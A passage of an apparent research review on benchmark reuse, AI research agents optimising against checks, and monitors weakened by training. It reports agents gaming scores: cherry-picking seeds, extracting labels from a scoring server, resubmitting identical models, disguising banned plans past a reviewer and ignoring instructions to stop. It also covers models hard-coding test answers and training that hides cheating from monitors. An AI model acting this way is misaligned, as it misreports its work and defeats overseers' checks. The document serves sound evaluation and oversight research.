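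A second agent read the explorer's records and compressed the method behind each of these models into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the reproducer, received only the prompt, starter code and the training data, so it could not see the validation data or the explorer's code or notes. One CIFAR-10 prompt gives the network's layers, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings.

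The explorers' scores on holdout data, which no agent saw, closely followed their validation scores on all eight tasks. Reproducers matched the explorer on 38 of the 41 models with either prompt length, counting a validation score less than about 5% worse in relative terms as a match. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a further language modelling test, where the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices, its result held up under compression to 16 tokens but collapsed at eight.

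The 5% tolerance is quite loose for some tasks. On the sentiment task, the explorer reaches 94% accuracy, so a reproducer needs only about 90% to match it. Reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 91% on that task's holdout data, so they would probably have passed too, as they probably would have on one of the tabular tasks. The results are more informative for the other tabular task, where an empty prompt gave only about 62% and the final models reached about 75%. Bertran and colleagues say that no empty-prompt run approached the later models.

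The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a calculation based on the number of possible 32-token prompts gives a margin of about 20 points on 5,000 cases and 62 points on 500. The guarantee covers only the reproducer's model, and the researchers acknowledge that it treats every token string as equally likely, although real prompts come from a much smaller set.

In a second experiment, the explorer received only the yes-or-no answers of the one-bit rule from the previous section. On all eight tasks, with three runs of each kind, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better on holdout data than those that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, the guaranteed margins were 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout were at most 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing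 among quite different methods, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. The validation sets for the classification tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which makes such effects easier to detect.

### Overfitting on purpose

If a model's advantage comes from the validation examples, a reproducer without those examples should lose it. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score and let them read the validation examples. They also shrank the validation set for five of the tasks, in one case to 200 examples, and added wrong labels in two. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. For 38 of the 102 models that set a new best score, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

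Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to come within 5% of the explorer on every one of these 38 models and on six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce therefore detected overfitting with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

These figures apply to agents that trained directly on the validation data, which is much cruder than overfitting through scores alone. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 similar models may produce an error of only a point or two, well inside the 5% tolerance. False alarms would also matter more where overfitting is rare. If 5% of models were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, nearly two in three failures to reproduce would be false alarms.

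The company could adapt the method by giving a second team a short description of how it trained its agent and asking that team to train a new one. The description would include no results from the hidden tasks. If the new agent cheats much more often on those tasks, the first agent's low cheating rate probably depended on something specific to them. But the comparison would not expose a blind spot such as the lookup table, because the second team's agent would probably use it too.

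### Many ways of being best

The idea that researchers react only to clear gains assumes that they agree on what a gain is. Allouah and Duchi study benchmarks with several criteria that users weight differently. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, with losses on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), where lower is better. If the tasks count equally, the second model beats the first, with an average loss of 0.4 against 0.5. If only the second task counts, the third model beats both. Each new model is the best under some weighting, so there is a reason to reveal its score, which also reveals any luck it had on the hidden sample. With a single ranking, most of that luck would have stayed hidden. The number of models that can become best in turn by a clear margin can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

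Allouah and Duchi calculate how many hidden cases a benchmark needs to accurately report the best score so far, under any weighting of its criteria, after k submissions from developers who adapt to the feedback. For a fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows with log k, as it does when nobody adapts. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the requirement grows with √k, the same rate as for general adaptive questions. That threshold only doubles when k rises from 100 to 10,000. The result describes the worst case and leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not show whether five or six criteria are enough to reach the √k rate in practice.

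Reporting only which model is best does not remove the √k requirement when there are many criteria. An analyst can submit pairs of models, one with an unknown score and one whose score is set to a chosen threshold, and use the winners to narrow down the unknown score by binary search. But if users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, without mixing criteria, the requirement reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

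Allouah and Duchi attacked four real benchmarks that each combine several language-model tasks. For each benchmark, they chose two existing models and built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models according to a random rule. Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only when it set a new record. Under task-by-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The final router followed the majority vote of the rules that had looked good, a version of the voting attack described earlier. The attacker had 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others.

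The table gives results over 250 random splits of the questions into reused and held-out sets. The score gap is the largest difference between the published best score and the best held-out score during the attack, and the table gives its 90th percentile across trials. A false winner ranks first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Score gap, task-by-task | Score gap, single score | False winners, task-by-task | False winners, single score |
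|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

On average, task-by-task feedback produced false winners in 95.2% of trials and single-score feedback in 48.5%. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw the scores of about 1,000 random routers under task-by-task feedback but only about two under single-score feedback. Releasing a score only when it improved by more than half a point cut false winners on that benchmark to 66.8% with task-by-task feedback and 8.4% with single-score feedback. Larger margins can hide real improvements.

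Allouah and Duchi stress that these attacks establish a vulnerability but not how often it affects ordinary development. Language model developers don't ordinarily submit 32,768 random routers. Measuring the ordinary effect, they say, would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh data.

### How far the reassurance extends to checks for exploits

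None of these studies measured a check for exploits, so applying their results to one is inference. The protections that seem to have worked for image benchmarks are probably weaker there, mainly because exploit checks tend to be small and concern rare events. With 50,000 images, a typical ImageNet model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so researchers can easily recognise a gain of one point. For the company's exploit rate, the standard error is 1.3 points, and clear gains become less common as exploits become rarer. If one version of the agent cheats on 1% of tasks and another on 0.5%, the better version will have the lower count on 500 tasks only about 77% of the time. At these rates, even halving the exploit rate is not a clear gain, so a team can't react only to clear gains. The Ladder may not help, because *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016)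 reports that a weakness in it causes severe overfitting on small samples.

The benchmark studies are also most reassuring about rankings, but a release decision depends on the actual exploit rate. In the replication by Recht and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 model still ranked first on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A similar increase in the exploit rate could make an acceptable agent unacceptable, whether the cause was reuse or a difference in the tasks.

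A check for exploits often reports several behaviours separately. The company's might give rates for early exits, falsified reports and rigged comparisons, plus the share of tasks solved. If the team keeps one version for its low rate of early exits and another for its high share of solved tasks, it is using several rankings, as in Allouah and Duchi's work. But the team will probably make dozens of comparisons, not thousands, so there should be much less overfitting than in their attacks.

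Patching may weaken the other protections. A patch is meant to change which tasks the agent cheats on, so successive versions may share fewer errors than image classifiers do. Whether the method stays short to describe depends on the patch. Running the tests in a separate process takes one sentence to explain and should work equally well on new tasks. Twenty rules that each block something the team saw in a flagged program take a page, and some of them may help only on the hidden tasks. Mania and colleagues also cite evidence that test sets are harder to overfit when each case has many possible classes, but a check for exploits usually has only two outcomes per task.

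Pressure to pass probably matters more when there is no later test. Kaggle participants also want to win, but they know that unseen data will decide the result, so overfitting the public leaderboard doesn't help them. If the company's release depends on the reused check itself, its team has no such deterrent.

The company will consult its check far less often than researchers consulted ImageNet, which helps, but how much it helps depends on the exploit rate. If ten equally good versions each cheat on 10% of tasks and their measurement errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will average about 8%. If each cheats on 1%, the lowest will average about 0.4%, less than half the true rate. These figures cover only the choice among versions, not any effect of reading the flagged programs.

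### Signs to look for

The table lists signs that help in judging how much overfitting to expect in a particular check. Bertran and colleagues tested reproduction directly, but the other signs rest mainly on the inferences above.

| What to look at | Reuse has probably done little harm | The result is probably too favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures the check finds | Hundreds | A handful or none |
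| Size of the gains the team acted on | Several standard errors | One or two standard errors |
| What the team saw | One score, with weights fixed beforehand | Separate scores for many behaviours, or the flagged cases |
| The changes the team made | A few general ones | Many rules for particular cases |
| What the result must decide | Which version is better | Whether the rate is below a limit |
| What happens next | A test on unseen cases | Release, on the strength of this check |
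| A new model, rebuilt from a short description | Scores about the same | Scores clearly worse |

A check can move from the middle column to the right-hand column during a single project. When the company's check flags 50 programs and a general fix reduces the count to 22, the drop is more than three standard errors, and reuse is unlikely to explain much of it. A later drop from five to two is only about one standard error, and by then the team has probably read every flagged program several times.

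## Automated researchers that optimise against checks

Much of the reassuring evidence about reused benchmarks comes from work by human researchers, who can try only so many ideas and tend to build on clear gains. AI research agents work much faster. If the company asks a team of them to lower its coding agent's exploit rate, they can submit hundreds of candidates within days. They usually share findings, so a trick that one agent discovers soon reaches the rest, and any guarantee has to be worked out as if the whole team were one analyst. Because they are told to improve a score, they may use any method that does so, including ones a person would recognise as irrelevant to the goal.

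Speed alone doesn't cause overfitting. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' study overfitted badly only when the researchers told them to maximise the validation score and let them read the validation examples. Two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examine the intermediate case, where agents pursue the highest score but can't read the test cases.

### The weak-to-strong study

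People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data, with mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do nearly as well as if the labels had been correct. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

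PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

For example, if the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents each started from a different research direction and reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined work took about 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

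The test labels stayed on a server, but agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score each time, so the test set guided the whole search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it was essentially a validation set. Because the 0.97 comes from cases the agents optimised against, the results on other data matter more.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. One was cherry-picking random seeds. A seed is a number that sets the random elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so changing it produces a slightly different model. In the extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model that scored best on the server, and used it to train the next generation.

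The winner's curse applies here as it does to checkpoints. Suppose the test has 500 cases, and an agent submits 20 models that each have a true accuracy of 75% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.75. The top scorer will look about 1.8 points more accurate than it is, which adds about 0.09 to the PGR if the full gap is 20 points. This overestimate may also grow over generations, since each new model learns from one that did well on these particular cases.

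Agents also extracted correct labels from the server. Each case had only two possible answers, so an agent could change a single prediction and see whether the score rose or fell. With 500 cases, 501 submissions would reveal every label. In practice, the agents extracted only the labels for the five predictions they were least sure of. If half of those predictions were wrong, correcting them would add half a percentage point of accuracy. A leaderboard like the Ladder would block this method, because one label changes the score by less than the minimum step.

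Other shortcuts came from the data. In a set of maths problems, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. For a set of programming problems, the researchers had collected solutions from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. The agents worked out how to group the solutions by source model and which groups were more often right. They also wrote and ran tests on the programs, which gave them the labels without using the weak or the strong model.

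For each subject, Wen and colleagues had a second set of test cases with a different kind of problem, such as harder programming tasks. Methods that exploited patterns in the data scored well on these too, probably because the researchers built both sets in much the same way, so both contained the patterns.

The researchers added patches, and the agents found new exploits. The researchers also found that capping submissions suppressed the gaming only when the cap was about ten in total across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

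Selection bias grows slowly with the number of models compared, which helps to explain this. The best of 1,000 equally good models scores about 3.2 standard errors above its true performance on average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of ten about 1.5, so a hundredfold cut only roughly halves the bias. Extracting five labels takes only about six submissions. A cap on submissions still limits how much the agents can learn about the test cases, but it doesn't make an exploitable scoring interface safe.

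### Whether the methods transferred

Wen and colleagues chose chat preferences for the main search because that task was the hardest to game. They then applied two of the resulting methods to the maths and programming data, adjusting only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on programming, because it relies heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

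They also tried one of the leading methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they elicited the larger model's knowledge poorly, because they only asked it to choose between two answers in a single token. That may be right, but there is no evidence yet that the method works at that scale.

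Overfitting to the test cases probably doesn't explain these failures. A method can work on every possible chat-preference case and still depend on something that code or a production data set lacks. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents optimise on several data sets at once, and that researchers test the results on new ones.

### Separate tests for optimising, choosing and reporting

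Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later put both recommendations into practice in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which first appeared under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

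The design gives each test a different job:

| Test | What the agents learn from it | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five optimised benchmarks | Scores after every submission | Which methods the agents develop |
| Three capability benchmarks | Pass or fail | Which methods the system disqualifies |
| One hidden benchmark | Nothing | Which of the leading methods the researchers audit |
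| Petri audit | Nothing | Nothing; the researchers only report it |

The agents optimise a score that discourages neglecting any benchmark. For each benchmark, the system calculates the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes, then takes the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 60% of the gap on all three benchmarks scores 60%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero, though the ordinary average is 60% in both cases.

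Agents submit trained models instead of predictions, so they can't work out the labels by changing one answer at a time. A separate program scores each model and returns only aggregate results. The hidden data is stored in a user account that the agents' processes don't have permission to read.

Before training, each agent writes a short paper describing its method, and the system freezes the text so that the agent can't reinterpret the method once it knows the score. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or a stronger model's answers. Another monitor rejects methods whose code doesn't match the paper. These rules make it easier to see what each agent did, but they don't remove selection bias. If 150 agents each describe a method in advance, one of them will still get the luckiest score.

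The hidden benchmark must measure the same type of misbehaviour as the optimised ones, using different material. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the data it is reading, only the hidden benchmark gives the model tools. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

The researchers did not always audit the best-scoring method, but compared the leading methods on the hidden benchmark and chose the one that did best there. Chen and colleagues point out that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice, although no agent had seen it. With about 200 cases per benchmark, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the researchers chose among three equally good methods with independent errors, the winner's hidden score would be about 3 points too high on average. This bias is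 small, but only the last test can give an unbiased result for the chosen method.

That last test is Petri, an open-source tool in which a language model invents scenarios and holds conversations of one, three or five turns with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers did not use Petri's results to select anything, so it remained an independent test. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length, including when the researchers applied the methods to larger models.

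### How much of the leaderboard is luck

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure, and that the winners closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also compared the winners with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best method beat the human ideas on all seven failures the humans worked on. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore biased upwards.

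With four benchmarks of 200 cases each and an untrained score of 50%, sampling error moves the combined score by about 3.5 percentage points. As a rough estimate, if 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, that bias would make the best look about 9 points better than it was. This is too small to explain most of the results, but it could account for about a third of the smallest of the ten gains, 26 points on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

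Some agents noticed the noise and tried to exploit it. After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitor may have missed some cheating, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

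Logs of similar runs elsewhere show the same behaviour. Where a language model graded the work, some agents noticed that identical submissions got different scores, and they kept resubmitting the same work even after people told them to stop. Others neglected the public metric and optimised the held-out score directly. Their scores rose steadily, so a researcher who looked only at the leaderboard could easily have missed this behaviour.

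The audits suggest that moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top makes a model little safer. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking for two failures, deception and prompt injection. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, and the difference between these two was well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1.

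Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, the small models may already have been as safe as their size and training time allowed, or the gains may be continuing too slowly to show up with four methods per failure. The winner's curse would also fit the same numbers. Whichever is right, a team choosing between a simple method from the middle of the ranking and a complicated winner should not assume that the winner is safer.

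### Optimising a single benchmark

Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection search, optimising against only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other benchmarks of the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% of the gap on the other.

They then ran a larger version on jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents. Each team optimised a different benchmark and improved its score on it, but its winning method was on average no better than the untrained model on the benchmarks it had not optimised. Many methods had taught the model to refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a separate test for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%.

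The agents in these experiments found changes that satisfied one way of measuring the failure. They never saw a test case, so they hadn't memorised any, and more cases from the same benchmark would not have fixed the problem. This gives the company another reason to add different kinds of exploit check before adding tasks under the stricter test.

### Agents also press against the safeguards

A pass-or-fail safeguard limits what agents can do, but they can still go right up to that limit. In the main study, a method failed the capability check only if its score was clearly below the untrained model's after allowing for sampling error. With 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, the check missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods all passed, even though they did worse at following exact instructions for all ten failures, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.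 Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

Something similar happened in longer runs, where 12 agents worked for a week on much larger models and optimised the Petri score itself. One rule rejected models that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained model. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method had a combined safety score of 48.0 but refused too much, and the best method that passed scored 21.6. That method was exactly at the refusal limit, and the winner on a 72-billion-parameter model cleared it by 0.001. In both cases the estimated refusal score was slightly worse than the untrained model's, and the method passed only because the difference was within the margin of error. The excess was tiny on a ten-point scale, but a search through hundreds of methods will tend to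 find the ones that a noisy limit lets through.

Petri was no longer an independent final test in these runs, or in an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best one produced a model with a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The attempts were guided by Petri scores and the 65% is the highest of them, so a fair comparison would need a different audit.

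### Failures that nobody has a benchmark for

These results are good evidence that agents can reduce a known kind of misbehaviour in a small model when several decent benchmarks for it exist, which is roughly the claim in the study's revised title. The study's methods trained the model for half an hour, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that the company's coding agent would go through.

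A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Reward hacking was the most successful of the ten cases, with 96% of the gap closed after only 44 methods. But the optimised benchmarks test behaviours such as pursuing a score the model has been told about or tampering with a grading rubric, and the hidden benchmark uses text-adventure games. The result is therefore little evidence about a coding agent that passes its tests with a lookup table. The winning method also lowered the model's score on school maths by 10 points.

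*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that optimisation is dangerous on tasks that have no clear success criteria and where human judgement is systematically flawed, because it removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Chen and colleagues reply that they judged their fixes by benchmarks set in advance instead of by open-ended human judgement. This is an advantage for the failures they chose, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks cover the misbehaviour that matters, which the scores cannot show.

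Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents with the same weights and training data make correlated mistakes, so many agreeing results may be weaker evidence than they appear. This concern also applies to the study's final test, because Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, searched for cheating, and acted as both auditor and judge in Petri. If Claude models tend to overlook some kind of misbehaviour, it could go undetected at every stage.

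Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures, finding better ways to estimate the probability of very rare behaviour, and automatically generating a test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. Someone would still have to notice those first examples. Until such tools exist, agents will make the most progress on failures that people can already measure, and a model's improving scores may give a false impression of progress on the rest.

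### Checklist for letting agents query a check

1. Accept trained models instead of predictions, and score them where the agents can't read the data.
2. Give the agents several benchmarks that measure the same failure in different ways, and combine them so that neglecting one is costly.
3. Return coarse results, ideally one bit, and ignore gains smaller than the noise.
4. Count the submissions of all agents that share findings as one series, and don't rely on a cap to stop gaming.
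5. Have each agent record its method before it sees a score, and read the logs as well as the leaderboard.
6. Retrain the leading methods with new seeds and report the average, which removes the luck of the seed but not the luck of the test cases.
7. Make the tests for side effects large enough to detect the smallest loss that would matter.
8. Use one hidden benchmark to choose among the leaders, and a different kind of test, which chooses nothing, for the final result.
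9. If the final test has influenced a choice, replace it before the next decision.

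## Testing whether an unused check still works

Keeping a check's results hidden prevents people and research agents from adapting to them, but the check may still stop working before anyone uses it. Suppose the company penalises its coding agent with one monitor during training and reserves another for the release decision. The agent gets no signal from the reserved monitor, but training against the first monitor changes the programs that the reserved monitor will have to judge. If both monitors respond to similar features of a program, training can make the agent's cheating look less suspicious to both, an effect researchers call feedback spillover. If the reserved monitor then flags nothing, the agent may have stopped cheating, or the monitor may no longer detect the cheating.

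Some checks are less exposed to this than others. The company's stricter test runs each program, so it catches an early exit whatever the rest of the program looks like. A monitor relies on cues that usually accompany cheating, and training can change the cues without removing the cheating. A probe can also weaken because it reads the activations of the model being trained. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) listed as an open question how much direct and indirect training pressure a model's written reasoning can undergo before monitoring becomes less effective. A few experiments have since begun to measure this.

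### Suspicion and separation

A monitor typically gives each program a suspicion score, say from 0 to 1, and flags the programs that score above a threshold. Two numbers describe how well it is working. The mean suspicion of exploits is the average score it gives to programs that really do cheat. The separation, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far the scores of exploits lie from those of honest programs:

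d′ = (μ_exploit − μ_honest) / √((σ²_exploit + σ²_honest) / 2)

Here μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation, so d′ is the gap between the two means in units of the typical spread. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen exploit scores higher than a randomly chosen honest program with probability Φ(d′/√2). This probability is the AUROC, a common measure of a detector's accuracy. The last column of the table also assumes that both sets have the same spread.

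| Separation (d′) | AUROC | Exploits caught when the monitor flags 5% of honest programs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 0.996 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 1.25 | 0.81 | 35% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |

Mean suspicion can fall while the separation stays the same. Suppose that before training, the reserved monitor's scores are normally distributed, averaging 0.7 for exploits and 0.4 for honest programs, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The separation is 3, and a threshold of 0.56 catches about 92% of exploits. If training lowers every score by 0.3, the separation is still 3, but the old threshold catches only about 5% of exploits. The monitor still distinguishes exploits from honest programs as well as before, and lowering the threshold to 0.26 restores the 92%. If the separation falls, a lower threshold can restore the catch rate only by flagging more honest programs.

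### Monitors left out of training

In 2026, researchers measured both numbers for monitors that took no part in training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems in which a single visible test decided the task reward, so the model could earn it by hard-coding the answer to that test. The model could solve at most about 60% of the problems honestly, so cheating earned more reward. The researchers subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to one monitor's suspicion score, and tracked the other monitors through the same run without using them.

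The experiment used six monitors. Four were language model judges. The weak judge had an AUROC of 0.9 on known examples and the strong one 0.99, and each had one version that read only the program and another that also read the model's reasoning. The other two monitors were probes, one for deception in general and one for exploits on these problems. Both probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Any drop in a probe's performance therefore came from changes in the text, not in the trained model's internal representations.

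| Source of the penalty | What happened to the other monitors |
|---|---|
| Weak judge | Exploits became less suspicious to the other version of the same judge, and the probes lost separation |
| Strong judge | Most of the others separated exploits from honest work better than before |
| Probe | All the judges lost a good deal of separation, perhaps more than the other probe did |
| None | Most monitors lost a little separation |

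The last row matters because a model that starts to cheat writes different programs even without a penalty, and this alone can reduce a monitor's performance. The researchers subtracted that loss before comparing the other rows.

The model rarely got past the strong judge. In the few cases where its exploits became slightly less suspicious to the strong judge, their suspiciousness to the weak judge fell by at least as much. This suggests that an agent able to deceive the best available judge would deceive weaker ones too. But the researchers extrapolated a long way from small changes, such as a score of 0.9 instead of 1.0.

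In one run, the penalty came from the weak judge that read both reasoning and program. The strong judge with the same access was held out, and its separation fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which lowered its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. Going by the table above, the share of exploits caught at a 5% false-alarm rate would drop from 98% to about 35%. The separation fell because the strong judge scored honest programs as more suspicious than before, not because it scored exploits more leniently. The weak judges and the probes ended with no separation. The weak judges gave exploits very low suspicion scores, while the probes gave nearly everything high scores.

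Across all runs, the suspicion scores of different monitors tended to fall together more than their separations did. If that pattern is real, a held-out monitor will more often need a new threshold than a replacement. The researchers were unsure how seriously to take it. They trained one model in one environment a few dozen times, and many of the intervals are wide. The averages in the table include only runs in which the model cheated on more than 10% of attempts at some point. The researchers could not have predicted whether training against a probe would help or harm the judges, and they don't know why some monitors lost less separation when the model trained against them than when it trained against a different monitor. The results are good evidence that spillover happens, but they only weakly indicate which pairs of monitors are safe.

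Spillover between judges also occurred with a second model and environment. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, where a smaller model could replace the function that tested its code, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. These figures come from three runs, and the intervals around the held-out judges' losses extend from about 12% to 51%. All four judges had performed about equally well on a fixed set of examples before training, so that test did not predict the losses.

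The same experiments show that a low exploit rate doesn't prove that a probe is intact. One probe, built from exploits in three earlier runs, kept reward hacking down in new runs. But the model's representations shifted away from it about as far as they had from an ordinary probe that failed to prevent hacking. The probe would therefore have been less reliable in later use than the exploit rate suggested.

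Training does not always weaken a signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a language model for correcting or withdrawing its own false statements. It reports that, after training, the probes identified good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. The result comes from one task and one training seed. During training, the probes read the original model's activations, so the trained model could not raise its reward by shifting its own representations. The company would have less reason for confidence if its probes read the activations of the agent being trained.

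### When a grader reads the reasoning by accident

A developer may unknowingly expose a reserved check to training. OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on its models' chains of thought, because it uses them to detect misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) assesses OpenAI's report on a failure to do so. During reinforcement learning for several recent models, language models that graded the attempts could read the chain of thought, so the reasoning may have influenced the reward. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training.

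According to the review, OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the exposure did little harm. The grader gave similar rewards whether or not it could read the reasoning, and the models' monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning, and the properties it examined did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments involved more affected attempts than any released model had.

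Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, judging that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. An unchanged score is moderately strong evidence because it rules out a large, easily measured effect, which was a real possibility beforehand. It can't rule out an effect too small for the measurement to detect, or one on something the score doesn't cover.

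The comparison of graders shows how coarse such a measurement can be. OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and used the disagreement between differently worded versions of the graders without access as a baseline. If those versions disagree on 3% of attempts, as Redwood thinks plausible, the test could not detect a change in 1% of them. Even a change that small could matter, because very small pressures can add up over the enormous number of attempts in a large training run. Redwood says the scale of OpenAI's training, which is commercially sensitive, is the most important fact missing from the report.

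Redwood illustrates the second gap with a hypothetical case. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning it without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitorability score would stay the same. These attempts would make up 15 in every million of the whole run. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Redwood put the chance that the exposure had suppressed something of this sort at perhaps 3%. It also thought that in such a case the model's reasoning would probably still reveal most harmful actions, and the main loss would be evidence about the model's aims.

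A developer who finds an accidental exposure can ask the questions that this case raises:

1. How many attempts did the exposed signal affect, and how large was the whole run?
2. How much did the signal change the reward, and what is the smallest change the comparison could have detected?
3. Did detection change between the last checkpoint before the exposure and the first one after it?
4. Does a repeat of the training without the exposure give a model with the same detection rate?
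5. Which behaviours would have left the score unchanged, and has anyone looked for them directly?

Reading transcripts can help with the last question if there are enough of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of attempts, a developer has to read about 3,000 transcripts. These have to come from before the exposure, since the behaviour may have disappeared afterwards.

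Outsiders depend on what a developer chooses to record and publish. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. Redwood later wrote that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting. It also warned against focusing only on accidental grading of the reasoning, since rewards for the final answer alone can change the reasoning too.

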